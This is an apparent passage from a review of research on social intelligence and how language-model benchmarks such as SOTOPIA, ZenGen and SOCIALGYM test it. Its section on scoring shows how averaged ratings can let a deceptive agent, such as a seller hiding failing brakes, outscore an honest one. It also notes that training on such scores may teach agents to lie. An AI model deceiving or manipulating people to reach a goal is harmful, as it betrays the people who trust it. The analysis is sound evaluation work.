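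### Perceiving, inferring and taking part

Lifeng Fan, Manjie Xu and colleagues brought several of these lines of work together in a review, *Artificial Social Intelligence*, published in March 2023. They describe social intelligence as sensing social events, inferring the goals and intentions of others, and facilitating social interaction. They therefore divide the subject into social perception, theory of mind and social interaction, and cover each first in people and then in computing. Like the earlier roboticists, they discuss other primates, and they hold that humans differ from their closest relatives more in social skills than in understanding of the physical world.

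The first two parts belong to the cognitive facet and the third to the behavioural facet, though its verb, "facilitates", is milder than Thorndike's "manage". The scheme is more convincing as a way of sorting research than as the sequence its order suggests, in which an agent perceives, then infers, then acts. Ruth failed only at acting, and Kismet took part in interactions without inferring.

Williams and colleagues give theory of mind a more central place. They begin with Thorndike and divide social intelligence into cognitive and behavioural parts. The behavioural part includes using social techniques to manipulate others, so a confidence man can still count as socially intelligent. But they also write that social intelligence can be considered the form theory of mind takes in adults. That makes the cognitive part the foundation, and they conclude that a machine that works with people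 needs an artificial theory of mind.

The paper calls social intelligence a strong predictor of how people perform in social interactions, but a few sentences later it says that no established, reliable tool exists to measure it. These statements can hardly both stand as written, because without a reliable measure nobody can know how strongly social intelligence predicts anything.

An artificial theory of mind, as they describe it, starts as a basic model of a team-mate. After each interaction the agent compares what the person did with what it had expected, and updates the model. It can then offer information before anyone asks, which researchers on teamwork call information push. (Answering a request is information pull.) Studies of human teams have found that the best ones are especially good at push. Suppose that an agent works with a nurse who is preparing for an operation:

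1. The agent notices that she is moving quickly and answering in single words.
2. It infers that she is busy, and that she doesn't know the patient's allergy record changed this morning.
3. It predicts that she will need to know before she draws up the next drug.
4. It tells her about the allergy in one sentence, and keeps a less urgent message about the rota for later.

Conte had called this overhelp. Theory of mind helps with the second and third steps. It is less clear whether theory of mind is enough for the fourth, where the agent has to decide when to speak and what to say.

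Williams and colleagues wanted people and agents to understand each other. People who can't tell why an agent does what it does may refuse to rely on it even when it is right, while people who trust it too much stop noticing its mistakes. An agent with a good model of its team-mate could explain itself in terms that the person will follow, and the person could then judge when to rely on it. Williams and colleagues also imagined an agent that helps to calm a dispute between a soldier and a local civilian by tracking what each of them believes and which customs they follow. They presented this as a possibility and gave no results. An agent that misread a gesture could make such a dispute worse.

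The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Army Research Office funded this work. DARPA's programme Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams aimed to build agents that could infer what their human team-mates knew and intended, and intervene with useful advice. Its researchers used a search-and-rescue task built in the computer game Minecraft, in which players look for casualties in a damaged building. Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara trained a program on recordings of people doing such a task to predict a player's intentions. They found that making the program's intermediate steps interpretable could improve its predictions under the right conditions. The program only watched and predicted, so the result concerns the cognitive facet.

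Williams and colleagues describe an experiment by Talone that paired a person with an autonomous robot. The robot reported whether certain objects were present, but some materials in its surroundings made it less reliable. Participants who received full information during training about how well the robot worked in different conditions were more likely than the others to rely on it appropriately. In particular, they were more likely to accept its reports in places without those materials.

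Williams and colleagues take this as a sign that training can give people something like a theory of mind of a machine. Knowing when a sensor fails may not merit that name, and is closer to what Thorndike called mechanical intelligence. The teamwork improved because the people had learned when to trust the robot, which didn't model its partners or adapt to them.

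## 2024 to 2026: how the definitions entered research on language models

### Five facets become six competencies

Weis and Süß's five facets of social intelligence reached language model researchers through papers written for computer scientists. Mathur, Liang and Morency (2024) adopted all five in *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents*, a position paper on the obstacles to building socially intelligent agents. They found 3,257 papers on the subject, published between 1979 and 2023. They begin their short history of the idea with Dewey and Lull, avoiding the common mistake of crediting Thorndike with the term.

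They describe the five facets as a prevalent model "developed with construct validation", which overstates the validation, since Weis and Süß's tests of the model never covered all five.

Mathur and colleagues call the facets competencies and rename understanding "social reasoning". The new name is unfortunate because it may lead readers to expect that a program that reasons well about mathematics will also reason well about people. Weis had found almost no correlation between social understanding and academic reasoning.

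Mathur and colleagues also added a sixth competency, social interaction, the ability to engage with others in "mutually co-regulated patterns". Weis and Süß had treated behaviour as a result of social intelligence, so under their definition Ruth's remark in the meeting did not show that she lacked it. By Mathur and colleagues' list, she lacks one of the six competencies.

There is a good argument for this addition, though Mathur and colleagues don't make it. A psychologist wants to know what Ruth is capable of, so it would be unfair to mark her down because she had a headache that day. Engineers can't make this excuse for a robot, because they are responsible for every step from its camera to its remark, and a patient upset by the robot won't care which component failed.

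Even so, the sixth competency, interaction, differs in kind from the other five because it uses them. If a robot mistakes a grimace for a smile and replies cheerfully, the same error makes it fail at both perception and interaction. A robot can also interact without much of the other five. Kismet and its visitors regulated each other quite well, although the robot could pick up only a few cues and remembered nobody.

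"Co-regulated" is also milder than Thorndike's "manage". A con man constantly adjusts to his victim, but he does it to control where the conversation goes.

Two of the older labels also changed meaning. Mathur and colleagues' social knowledge includes facts and norms, so it again covers table manners, which Weis and Süß had excluded. Social creativity had meant thinking of many interpretations of the same situation, but Mathur and colleagues define it as counterfactual reasoning, or working out how things would have gone if something had been different. They add that people sometimes call it theory of mind.

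That last remark could confuse readers, because theory of mind belongs with understanding. A typical false-belief question has one right answer, whereas a person scores well on a test of social creativity by thinking of several possible reasons for, say, a colleague's laugh. Two researchers could therefore classify the same benchmark differently, one under reasoning and the other under creativity.

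Mathur and colleagues also question whether there is always a correct answer for a socially intelligent agent to find. They point out that a person exists regardless of what anyone thinks, but is a friend only because people regard him as one. They say the same of rapport and tension. The people in a conversation may disagree about how much rapport there was, and observers who label the recording may disagree with all of them. Researchers usually take the majority label or an average. Mathur and colleagues would prefer models to describe the situation in words, because a description can include more than one view.

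This is good advice for rapport. It helps less with determining whether the new colleague felt humiliated, which is a matter of fact regardless of what the others in the room thought.

### Tracing a quotation

In October 2025 Liu and colleagues quoted both Thorndike and Vernon in their review of AI systems that interpret human behaviour. Both quotations differ from the originals but match the versions that Weis and Süß had printed twenty years earlier.

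| | Original | Weis and Süß | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorndike, just before "act wisely" | a dash and "to" | "and to" | "and to" |
| Vernon's first item | getting along with people in general | knowledge of social matters | knowledge of social matters |
| Susceptibility to the group | included | missing | missing |
| Insight into strangers | passing moods and lasting traits | "moods or personality traits" | "moods or personality traits" |
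| Form of Vernon's definition | one list | two quotations, the cognitive one first | two quotations, the cognitive one first |

The "and" in Thorndike's definition is weak evidence by itself, because it is an easy slip that several authors have made. The quotation from Vernon is much stronger evidence, because two papers that leave out the same words from a quotation and rearrange the rest in the same order probably depend on a common source. Liu and colleagues also quote Wedeck's 1947 definition, as Weis and Süß do, and cite the 2013 article by Conzelmann, Weis and Süß.

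The wording therefore very probably comes from Weis and Süß's chapter. Liu and colleagues may have copied it from the chapter itself or from a later author who had done so. Weis and Süß may also have taken their rewording of Vernon from somebody else.

AI researchers could also have found the older wording in their own field. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) gives Vernon's list almost in full and in the original order, including susceptibility to the group. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Artificial Social Intelligence (HC-ASI)*, quote Thorndike's sentence with its original dash. They also remark that he did not try to work out the internal structure of social intelligence, which is easier to see when his sentence is not split into parts.

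Liu and colleagues infer from their two quotations that both definitions have a "dual nature", and say that Thorndike and Vernon emphasised it. Both definitions cover understanding and behaviour, but later readers divided them into these two parts. Vernon's list looks divided in the review because someone had already split it into two quotations.

### What researchers have built

Liu and colleagues used this division to find out which parts of social intelligence researchers were building into their systems. They searched four databases for papers published between January 2021 and August 2025, combining names for language models with phrases such as "social cue" and "human behavior", and with terms for analysing video or sound. The search found 1,350 papers, 951 of them in the database of IEEE, a professional body for engineers.

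They then read the papers in full and kept 176. To qualify, a system had to include a language model and process nonverbal cues, such as gaze or tone of voice, from images or sound. They excluded systems that relied mainly on body-worn sensors. Many of the researchers behind these papers had never described their work as social intelligence.

Five members of the team coded 15 papers by hand and drew up a codebook. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, coded the rest. It had to extract quotations and give reasons before choosing codes, which people then checked and corrected. The team also compared the model's codes with independent human ones on random samples of 30 papers. Agreement on ethical risks was .717, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

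They took their six competencies from Mathur and colleagues and from the psychologists, and recorded whether each system had them.

| Competency | What counted | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | detecting social signals, such as an emotion or the direction of a gaze | 100% |
| Knowledge | using norms, roles or context to interpret a situation | 97.7% |
| Reasoning | inferring intentions, hidden states or causes | 95.5% |
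| Memory | keeping and retrieving social information | 69.5% |
| Interaction | adapting to others in a real-time exchange | 41.8% |
| Creativity | producing new and socially effective responses | 18.1% |

(The exact percentages fit a total of 177 papers rather than 176, so someone probably counted one paper too many. It makes no difference to the result.)

The figure for perception was almost certain to be 100 per cent, because the review only included systems that had it. Perception also covers more in the review than it did for Weis and Süß, who would have counted recognising an emotion as understanding. All the figures describe what researchers attempted, so a system that usually mistakes embarrassment for amusement still counts as having perception.

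The share of systems counted as having social interaction may overstate how interactive the systems were. Liu and colleagues classified 57.4 per cent of the systems as observers, which mostly analysed recordings. Another 22.7 per cent responded when someone addressed them. Only 35 systems (19.9 per cent) took an active part, for example by giving instructions or setting goals. Even if all 35 were among the 74 or so counted as having social interaction, they would make up less than half of that group.

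Nearly 70 per cent of the systems had some form of memory, but only 8.5 per cent dealt with long-term behaviour, so much of the remembering probably took place within a single session. Dautenhahn's robot, which had to recall who had failed to return its battery, would have needed memory that lasted across sessions.

Most systems (63.6 per cent) also analysed people one at a time, even in groups. This seriously limits a program that watches Ruth's meeting, because the new colleague's laugh is late only compared with everyone else's.

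The language model often received very little of what the cameras and microphones recorded. Its input included text in 171 of the 176 papers, and much of that text was transcripts or captions that other programs had made from the recordings. A transcript might show that the colleague laughed but not that he began half a second after the others. Liu and colleagues describe work by Ng and colleagues, who generated a listener's reactions from transcripts alone. This succeeded surprisingly often but had trouble with sarcastic jokes, where the speaker's tone contradicts the words. Hyun and colleagues had a model reason about why people laugh, and it did better when the text included numbers for the pitch and intensity of the voice.

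Researchers tested most of these systems by technical measures:

| Evaluation | Papers |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Technical measures only, such as accuracy | 89 |
| People's responses only | 4 |
| Both | 73 |

Researchers used benchmarks in 101 papers. They used established ones in 55, adapted existing ones in 17, and made their own in 29.

Liu and colleagues found that 77 of the 176 papers (44 per cent) included some human-centred assessment, which doesn't fit their description of it as rare. Their complaint makes more sense if it is about what the researchers asked. The most common methods were surveys and interviews, and the measures included how easy the system was to use, how much people had learned and whether a robot seemed empathetic. None of these shows directly whether a system handled somebody well, since people may like a robot even when it has given them bad advice.

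In 79 papers the researchers didn't mention ethics, while in 75 they took at least one concrete precaution, most often to protect privacy. Deception came up 17 times as an unsolved problem and only four times as one that researchers had done something about. Deception matters more as systems move from observing people to influencing them, because a program might then start to gain people's trust and exploit it.

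Liu and colleagues conclude from this that researchers have largely optimised the cognitive facet and neglected the behavioural one. This is true of the systems they reviewed, but it can't be extended to AI in general, because they selected papers about interpreting human behaviour. Their criteria excluded text-only chatbots that comfort, advise or bargain with people, which are the most obvious examples of machines that act socially. They acknowledge that their search terms may have favoured audiovisual work, and that they concentrated on how systems interpret people rather than on what systems produce.

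A survey of the material they left out, *Social Intelligence Data Infrastructure* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), gives better support for a general imbalance. It collected 480 datasets from publications in computational linguistics between 2001 and October 2023, and two of the researchers sorted them by main purpose. Of these datasets, 64.2 per cent dealt with understanding people's minds, 22.7 per cent with behaviour and 3.8 per cent with social situations, while 9.4 per cent covered more than one of these. The method probably exaggerates the difference a little, because a set of conversations counted as being about minds if its makers had collected it only to recognise what speakers intended. But the gap is wide, and the datasets were not chosen for their pictures of faces.

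### Current definitions compared

Li and colleagues had sorted the datasets by their own definition, which divides social intelligence into three parts. Cognitive intelligence is understanding what others intend, believe and feel. Situational intelligence is awareness of the social context, including norms, culture and who is speaking. Behavioural intelligence is communicating and acting to achieve social goals, by sharing information, influencing people or maintaining relationships.

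Situational intelligence is mostly what Vernon called knowledge of social matters, so it belongs to the cognitive facet. Separating it is still useful. Ruth understood her colleague's feelings well, but she may have missed that a remark has a different effect in front of a whole meeting than in the corridor.

For behavioural intelligence, Li and colleagues cite Vernon as well as Moss and Hunt on maintaining relationships, and Weinstein on influence. Weinstein had written about manipulating other people's responses, which would count a successful con artist as socially intelligent. Li and colleagues also warn that a single fixed dataset may be unable to capture social intelligence, because people keep adapting to one another.

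Pan and colleagues approached the matter from the literature on artificial social intelligence. They noticed that some authors use the phrase for an ability and others for a system that has the ability, and they chose the first meaning. They found four emphases in earlier definitions:

- interacting naturally, in words and otherwise, while observing social norms
- inferring what others believe, want and intend
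- recognising, understanding, expressing and regulating emotions
- understanding one's own role and behaving accordingly

They argue that a machine needs all four. The last is the most distinctive, because it makes good behaviour depend on who is acting. The new colleague may need to hear from a friend that he should find another job, but if the company's software assistant tells him so, he may take it as a message from the management.

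Pan and colleagues treat fairness, honesty and respect as principles for designing socially intelligent machines, while Ana Paiva includes social responsibility in her definition of social intelligence. A chatbot that skilfully talks lonely people into spending money could therefore be socially intelligent but badly designed according to Pan and colleagues, whereas by Paiva's definition it would fall short in social intelligence. Dewey kept social intelligence and responsibility separate in 1909, and there is some reason to prefer that. If responsibility is part of the ability, any evidence that a program manipulates people well counts as evidence that it lacks social intelligence, which makes the danger harder to describe.

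Pan and colleagues also worry that people who get used to a companion that is always considerate, available and untiring may lose patience with human beings, who can't be like that for long. Such a companion would rate very highly under Moss and Hunt's definition because it gets along so well with its user.

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines social intelligence in language models as inferring one's own and others' mental states and producing behaviour that suits the context, while staying consistently in role. The definition draws on a review of existing benchmarks. It includes role-playing because language models may drift out of character, whereas people are naturally consistent. Psychologists had not needed to mention this requirement. Consistency is useful in a program that plays a game character, but it has little to do with dealing well with people, since a model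 playing a bully may have to be unpleasant throughout to stay in role.

Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, stay closer to the psychologists. They cite Thorndike, again with an "and" before "act wisely", and Marlowe's 1986 study. They also cite two popular authors, Karl Albrecht and Daniel Goleman. Albrecht's definition is about getting along with people and gaining their cooperation. Goleman distinguishes social awareness from social facility, which is using that awareness to interact effectively. Zamani and colleagues say they follow Li and colleagues in distinguishing a cognitive and a behavioural aspect, but Li and colleagues also had a third, situational intelligence. It has dropped out, much as susceptibility to the group dropped out of Vernon's list.

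They define behavioural intelligence as selecting and executing actions that achieve social goals. In their test, a program reads an opinion posted online and two replies, then rates how persuasive each reply is. It succeeds if it gives the higher rating to the reply that changed the poster's mind. The test covers selecting an action but not executing it, because the program never has to persuade anyone. Moss had tested social judgment similarly by asking students to tick the best way of dealing with a complaining employee. The new test has a better answer key, since the person who posted the opinion decided which reply had worked.

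| Definition | Cognitive facet | Behavioural facet | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues | perception, knowledge, memory, reasoning, creativity | mutually regulated interaction | none |
| Li and colleagues | mental states, social context | attaining social goals | none |
| Pan and colleagues | mental states, others' emotions | natural interaction, expressing emotion | behaving as one's role requires |
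| Paiva | perceiving and interpreting signals | taking part, acting appropriately, forming relationships, adapting | social responsibility |
| Wang and colleagues | one's own and others' mental states | behaviour that suits the context | staying in role |
| Zamani and colleagues | beliefs, emotions, intentions | selecting and executing actions that achieve social goals | none |

All six definitions include both facets, which is more than most psychologists' definitions did between 1933 and 2005. They differ mainly over what makes behaviour good. Li and colleagues and Zamani and colleagues judge it by whether it achieves a goal, while Wang and colleagues judge it by whether it suits the situation. These standards can conflict. An employee who wants to stop the manager's jokes might do best to embarrass him publicly, but doing so in a meeting would be inappropriate. Anyone building a benchmark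 has to choose which standard to apply in such cases, and that choice could change which of two programs ranks higher.

### What the public counts as social intelligence

The public also judges whether machines are socially intelligent. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 adults in the United States in April 2026. They recruited participants through the online service Prolific and did not treat them as representative of the country. Half of the participants used a chatbot every day, and nearly three quarters had never used a robot.

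Of the participants, 89 per cent said they had dealt with an AI agent that seemed socially intelligent, and nearly all of these meant a chatbot. Fewer (63.5 per cent) agreed that current AI agents have social intelligence, so at least a quarter of the sample said they had dealt with an agent that seemed socially intelligent but did not agree that current agents are. Some of them may have had other, clumsier agents in mind when answering the second question. Others may have been distinguishing between seeming to have social intelligence and having it, the distinction that had divided the roboticists.

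The participants also described in their own words what made an agent seem socially intelligent, or what would convince them that one was. Two researchers developed categories from some of the answers, and a language model sorted the rest into those categories.

| Ability | Share of participants who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Managing the flow of a conversation | 36.0% |
| Communicating like a human being | 31.5% |
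| Grasping the current situation or what the user wants | 30.0% |
| Recognising emotions | 29.5% |
| Expressing empathy | 27.0% |
| Offering help unprompted | 25.0% |
| Doing tasks competently | 23.5% |
| Following social norms | 14.5% |
| Remembering things from earlier sessions | 12.0% |
| Expressing emotions of its own | 9.5% |

Participants mentioned both facets, and behaviour most often. Almost a quarter also mentioned competence at tasks, which a psychologist would want to keep out of a test of social intelligence so that the test doesn't measure other abilities.

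The ratings showed the same pattern. People who thought that current agents recognise emotions and respond to them appropriately were especially likely to credit them with social intelligence (a correlation of .64). The correlation was .55 for understanding right and wrong, and lowest, at .37, for acting with a purpose of their own. But all seven rated qualities correlated with the overall judgment, and some of this may be the halo effect that had troubled Stricker, since someone who likes their chatbot may rate it highly on everything.

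Participants who saw more social intelligence in current agents were also more willing to use such agents themselves, for example one that monitors a hospital patient's emotional state and alerts staff to distress. Ten per cent of all participants raised manipulation as a concern, and 8 per cent worried that users would overestimate how much an agent understands about people.

Two participants, 1 per cent of the sample, rejected the idea that an AI agent could be socially intelligent. They held that social intelligence requires genuine feeling, understanding or an inner experience like a human being's, which they thought AI agents cannot have. Some of the other participants may have agreed, because the researchers asked which abilities mattered and did not ask anyone whether inner experience was necessary. The researchers also showed everyone a definition of social intelligence before the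 first question, which may have discouraged people from offering a different one.

None of the six definitions in the earlier table requires inner experience. Dautenhahn had come closest to the two objectors' view, since she doubted that manipulating symbols alone was enough to understand people.

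## 2019 to 2026: testing AI systems for social intelligence

### Questions with fixed answers

The first large tests of social intelligence for AI systems were multiple-choice questions, much like the ones Moss set in 1925. *Social IQa* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) contains nearly 38,000 questions about everyday events. In one, Jordan leans towards Tracy to tell Tracy a secret, and the program has to choose why. The correct answer is so that nobody else hears. *Social-IQ* (Zadeh, Chan and colleagues, 2019) has questions about videos of people, so a program can use faces and voices as well as words.

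Both tests belong to the cognitive facet. They cover roughly what Vernon called knowledge of social matters and insight into strangers' moods, and neither requires a program to interact with anyone. In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) objected that such tests are static and noted that some were becoming too easy for the newest models.

*Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) takes harder questions from real life, starting from the 1,000 most popular posts of 2023 in a Reddit forum for relationship advice. In one post, the boyfriend of the writer's roommate has stayed in their apartment for over a month, is rude, and goes through the writer's belongings. One question is how the writer can deal with him. The correct answer is to check what the lease says about guests, involve the landlord if necessary, and consider asking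 for a lock on the bedroom door. One wrong answer is that the writer may feel frustrated and violated and should address the behaviour. It is wrong only because it answers a different question about the same post, about how the writer feels.

Two of the test's five abilities involve understanding people, and the other three involve acting (presenting oneself, influencing others and meeting their needs). But a model only has to choose the best advice from four options, as in Moss's question about the complaining employee.

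GPT-3.5 did best of 13 models in early 2024, scoring 55.2 per cent, just ahead of the generally stronger GPT-4 with 54.4. Guessing would give 25 per cent. One old model got 0.4 per cent, presumably because it failed to answer in the required form. GPT-3.5 may have had an unfair advantage, because Xu and colleagues had used it to write the correct answers from the five most popular replies to each post, as well as some of the wrong answers. Experts removed faulty questions, but a model may still be more likely to choose answers in its own wording.

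Xu and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from each model. Most models erred mainly through superficial friendliness. When somebody had harmed the person in the story, the models recommended tolerance however serious the harm was. Models scored higher when told to be disagreeable than when told to be agreeable, and telling them to show high social intelligence lowered their scores. A model that always advises tolerance takes Moss and Hunt's definition of social intelligence, getting along with others, too far.

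Scores have risen since. *ZenGen* (2026) reports results for 20 models on 3,481 questions about 284 social situations. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 72.1 per cent, followed by GPT-5.4 with 69.4. On ToMBench, an older set of questions about theory of mind, at least one current model scores 90 per cent or more in about half of the categories.

The new questions are harder partly because of their format.

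| Format | Questions | Average score of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the one correct answer | 713 | 94.5% |
| Choose all the correct answers | 626 | 55.6% |
| Judge a statement | 1,661 | 64.1% |
| Write an answer | 481 | 62.9% |

(These averages can't all be right. Weighted by the number of questions, they imply an overall average of about 69 per cent, but the published overall scores of the 20 models average 61 at most.)

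The paper attributes the drop on questions with several correct answers to models noticing one social cue and losing track of the others. The scoring could produce much of the drop by itself. A model gets credit only for exactly the right set of answers. If a question has four options and the model judges each correctly 86 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will get all four right only

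.86⁴ ≈ .55

or 55 per cent of the time. Psychologists had met the same problem when the type of test affected whether social intelligence looked like a separate ability.

Qi and colleagues took more care than most over what each question measures. They consulted 23 experts on the framework and had all 137 questions checked by 12 evaluators who hadn't written any of them. A model ranks three possible responses from best to worst and gets credit only if the whole order is correct, so guessing would score about 17 per cent. Five leading models from the spring of 2026 averaged 75.1 per cent, while 14 Chinese adults averaged 70.4. The experts had chosen the correct order, so the result means that the models agreed with the experts somewhat more often than the adults did.

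One question is about a first meeting, and one of the options is to bow at 180 degrees. Ten of the 14 adults ranked the bow last. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ranked it second every time, and GPT-5.5 explained it as a sign of politeness. Both models ranked the right option first, so an ordinary multiple-choice question would not have revealed the mistake.

### Tests written for people

Other researchers gave language models the tests that psychologists use on people. *Artificial intelligence and social intelligence* (Sufyan, Fadhel and colleagues, 2024) compared three chatbots with 180 counselling psychology students in Saudi Arabia on a social intelligence scale. GPT-4 outscored all the students. Bing outscored half of the doctoral students and 90 per cent of the bachelor's students, and Google Bard did about as well as the bachelor's students.

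*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) compared five chatbots with 276 people on a test of what to do in a described situation, like the first part of Moss's test. Three of the chatbots did significantly better than the people. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports how six models did on five tests of understanding and managing emotions. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people in the original studies of those tests.

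All three studies mainly measured the cognitive facet, because the chatbots judged written situations and did not deal with people. It is also unclear whether a score means the same thing for a model as for a person.

One difficulty is that the model may have met the questions before. Xu and colleagues warn that developers have probably trained models on text that includes the classic tests. Suppose that a model has memorised the answers to 40 per cent of a test and can work out 55 per cent of the rest. It will score

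.40 + .60 × .55 = .73

which makes it look considerably better than it would on fresh questions. Memory is unlikely to explain everything, however. Schlegel and her colleagues also had ChatGPT write new versions of the five tests, and people found these about as difficult as the originals. A program that can do this has learned how such questions work, and not only their answers.

Even with new questions, the score would be hard to interpret. Hendel and Brysbaert found that people's scores on emotion tests rose with vocabulary but were unrelated to how people described their social lives. Language models are trained on far more text than any person reads, so we'd expect them to do well on whatever part of these tests depends on vocabulary and general knowledge. We can't assume that a model's score reflects how it would do in social life when that connection is doubtful even for people.

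We can also conclude more from a person's high score than from a chatbot's, because people share basic abilities. A counselling student who picks the right answers can normally also notice that a client has gone quiet, and remember next week what the client was upset about. The test doesn't need to check these abilities in students, but a chatbot may lack either of them.

Zamani and colleagues checked a test they had written for machines against the Tromsø Social Intelligence Scale, a questionnaire on which people rate themselves. Three people took both tests, and they ranked in the same order on the machine test's behavioural task as on the questionnaire's social skills part. Two unrelated rankings of three people match one time in six, so this is very weak evidence, and Zamani and colleagues call it preliminary.

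### Role-played conversations

SOTOPIA, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests how a model interacts with another speaker. Two models, or a model and a person, play characters with private goals. In one scenario, a buyer wants an antique chair for $80 and the seller wants $90. On each turn, a player can speak, gesture, act or do nothing. The conversation lasts up to 20 turns, and either player can leave early. SOTOPIA has 90 scenarios and 40 characters with different personalities, jobs and secrets.

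A conversation between players comes much closer to testing what Thorndike meant by "manage" than any multiple-choice question does, and it also tests the ability to get along with people, which Vernon included in his definition. After the conversation, a judge scores each player on seven dimensions. The judge is usually another language model, so Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with those of human judges.

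| Dimension | Range | What the judge considers | Correlation between GPT-4 and human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | how far the player achieved its private goal | .71 |
| Material benefit | −5 to 5 | what it gained or lost financially | .62 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | whether relations with the other improved | .56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | whether it behaved naturally and in character | .45 |
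| Social rules | −10 to 0 | whether it broke norms or laws | .33 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | whether it learned something new and important | .33 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | whether it kept what it wanted to hide | .22 |

(The correlations are for characters played by models.)

*ALSO* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode in which Sophia must tell her cousin's partner, Jasmine, to leave her house. Jasmine's goal is to stay and remain on good terms with the family. With no further instructions, the models playing them keep repeating the same positions. Sophia asks Jasmine to find somewhere else, Jasmine asks for a week to show that she can change, and Sophia repeats her decision. This continues until time runs out, and the reward is zero.

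Li, Yi and colleagues then let the program choose one of 12 strategies before every turn and add it to the character's description. A small neural network, trained as the conversations proceed, predicts how much reward each strategy would bring. The program keeps a running score S for each strategy and draws one at random by these rules:

new S = .9 × old S + predicted reward

chance of choosing the strategy ∝ exp(10 × S)

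If one strategy's predicted reward is always .02 higher than another's, its lead in S gradually grows to .2, which makes the program about seven times as likely to choose it as the other. The factor of .9 gives older predictions less weight, because a tactic that worked early in a conversation may stop working once the other speaker has adapted.

In the new version of the episode, Sophia acknowledges Jasmine's position and suggests that Jasmine stay a little longer to make the move easier. Jasmine offers to start looking for another place straight away and asks for a couple more weeks. Sophia agrees, and the reward is about 0.89 out of 1.

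On the hardest scenarios, the method raised the average goal score from 6.52 to 7.11 and the relationship score from 1.32 to 2.43, so the improvement in relationships did not come at the expense of the goal. But both speakers were programs, and Xu and colleagues had found that models tend to be too tolerant. A person in Sophia's position who had already made up her mind might not have given way after one sympathetic exchange.

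An episode of 20 turns also can't show how a program handles a long relationship. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) extends the test to long series of interactions. Models with a simple memory got worse at reaching their goals as the series went on, whereas people continued to do well. This result is consistent with Dautenhahn's view that social intelligence depends on an agent's history with particular individuals.

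### Whether the scoring rewards manipulation

A score based only on reaching a private goal rewards manipulation, because a model that lies to Sophia until she lets it stay has reached its goal. Zhou and colleagues include the other dimensions because people usually want several things at once, such as getting a good price and staying on speaking terms with the buyer.

The usual overall score is the average of all seven scores. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) presents this average as an agent's comprehensive social intelligence. Every scale spans ten points, so a point counts the same on each, and a gain on one can offset a loss on another. One of Zhou and colleagues' tasks is to sell an old BMW for at least $3,400. Suppose the car also has failing brakes, a detail not in the original task. An honest seller mentions the brakes and accepts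 a low price, while a dishonest seller hides the problem and gets more than he asked for.

| | Honest seller | Confidence man |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 3 | 10 |
| Material benefit | 1 | 5 |
| Relationship | 2 | 2 |
| Believability | 9 | 9 |
| Social rules | 0 | −10 |
| Knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Secrets | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2.71 | 2.86 |

The confidence man wins even with the lowest possible mark for social rules. The relationship score could change this, but only if the judge considers what happens after the conversation, because the buyer leaves happy and won't think badly of the seller until he discovers that the brakes don't work. If the judge therefore gave −5 for the relationship, the confidence man's average would fall to 1.86. The secrets score favours him because he keeps his intentions hidden.

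The judge, GPT-4, may not give such a low score. It agreed only weakly with people on social rules and least on secrets, and it often scored both more generously than they did. A tester who wanted to exclude the confidence man could require a minimum score for social rules before counting the other scores, but would also need a better judge of when a player has broken those rules.

The results in ALSO suggest that the scoring doesn't discourage manipulation, though it doesn't favour it over honest methods either. One strategy is to press for immediate agreement by implying that the offer won't last or that the agent has attractive alternatives. Another is to downplay interest in what the agent wants most. Agents averaged 3.79 without a strategy and more with every strategy, including these two. Rational argument and treating disagreement as useful did best, with 4.00.

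Scoring errors matter more when developers train models on the scores. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), for example, trains an agent using GPT-4's ratings. This reinforces whatever behavior GPT-4 rates highly, so if the ratings don't penalize lies that achieve the agent's goals, the agent may learn to lie.

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tests models on 22 games whose rules determine who wins. Some of the games require deception. In Resistance, for example, hidden spies try to get onto a team and sabotage it. Lying well is part of the task, and all the players have agreed to this, unlike someone buying a car. GPT-5-mini was the best of ten models at playing against the spies but only average as a spy, which suggests that detecting deception and practising it are different skills.

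He and colleagues also asked a language model to score the games by SOTOPIA's method. In 92.5 per cent of comparisons, the player with the higher score had also done better by the rules of the game. This suggests that a model judge can tell who got what they wanted, but it doesn't show whether the judge would notice if they got it unfairly.

### People as partners and judges

Zhou and colleagues also had people play SOTOPIA with GPT-4 and with each other, without telling them who or what their partner was. They used 20 difficult tasks. On the goal scale from 0 to 10, these 2023 results were:

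| Player | Partner | Goal | Social rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | person | 4.85 | 0 |
| Person | GPT-4 | 5.95 | −.60 |
| Person | person | 6.15 | −.10 |

People averaged 17 words per turn, compared with 46 for GPT-4, and bargained better. As a buyer with a target price of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering exactly that, so the price could only go up. A person with the same target opened at $400. When two players had to agree on music, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each choose a few songs, whereas people held out for what they wanted.

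The comparison favours people somewhat, because Zhou and colleagues picked the tasks that were hardest for GPT-4. Tasks picked because people found them hard might have produced a smaller gap or none. People also broke a few more social rules, according to the judge, so part of their advantage may have come from being less scrupulous.

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 6.52 in the ALSO experiments without any strategies, higher than people scored in 2023. The newer experiments used 14 hard scenarios instead of 20, a different judge, and another program as the partner, so the scores don't show that models have overtaken people.

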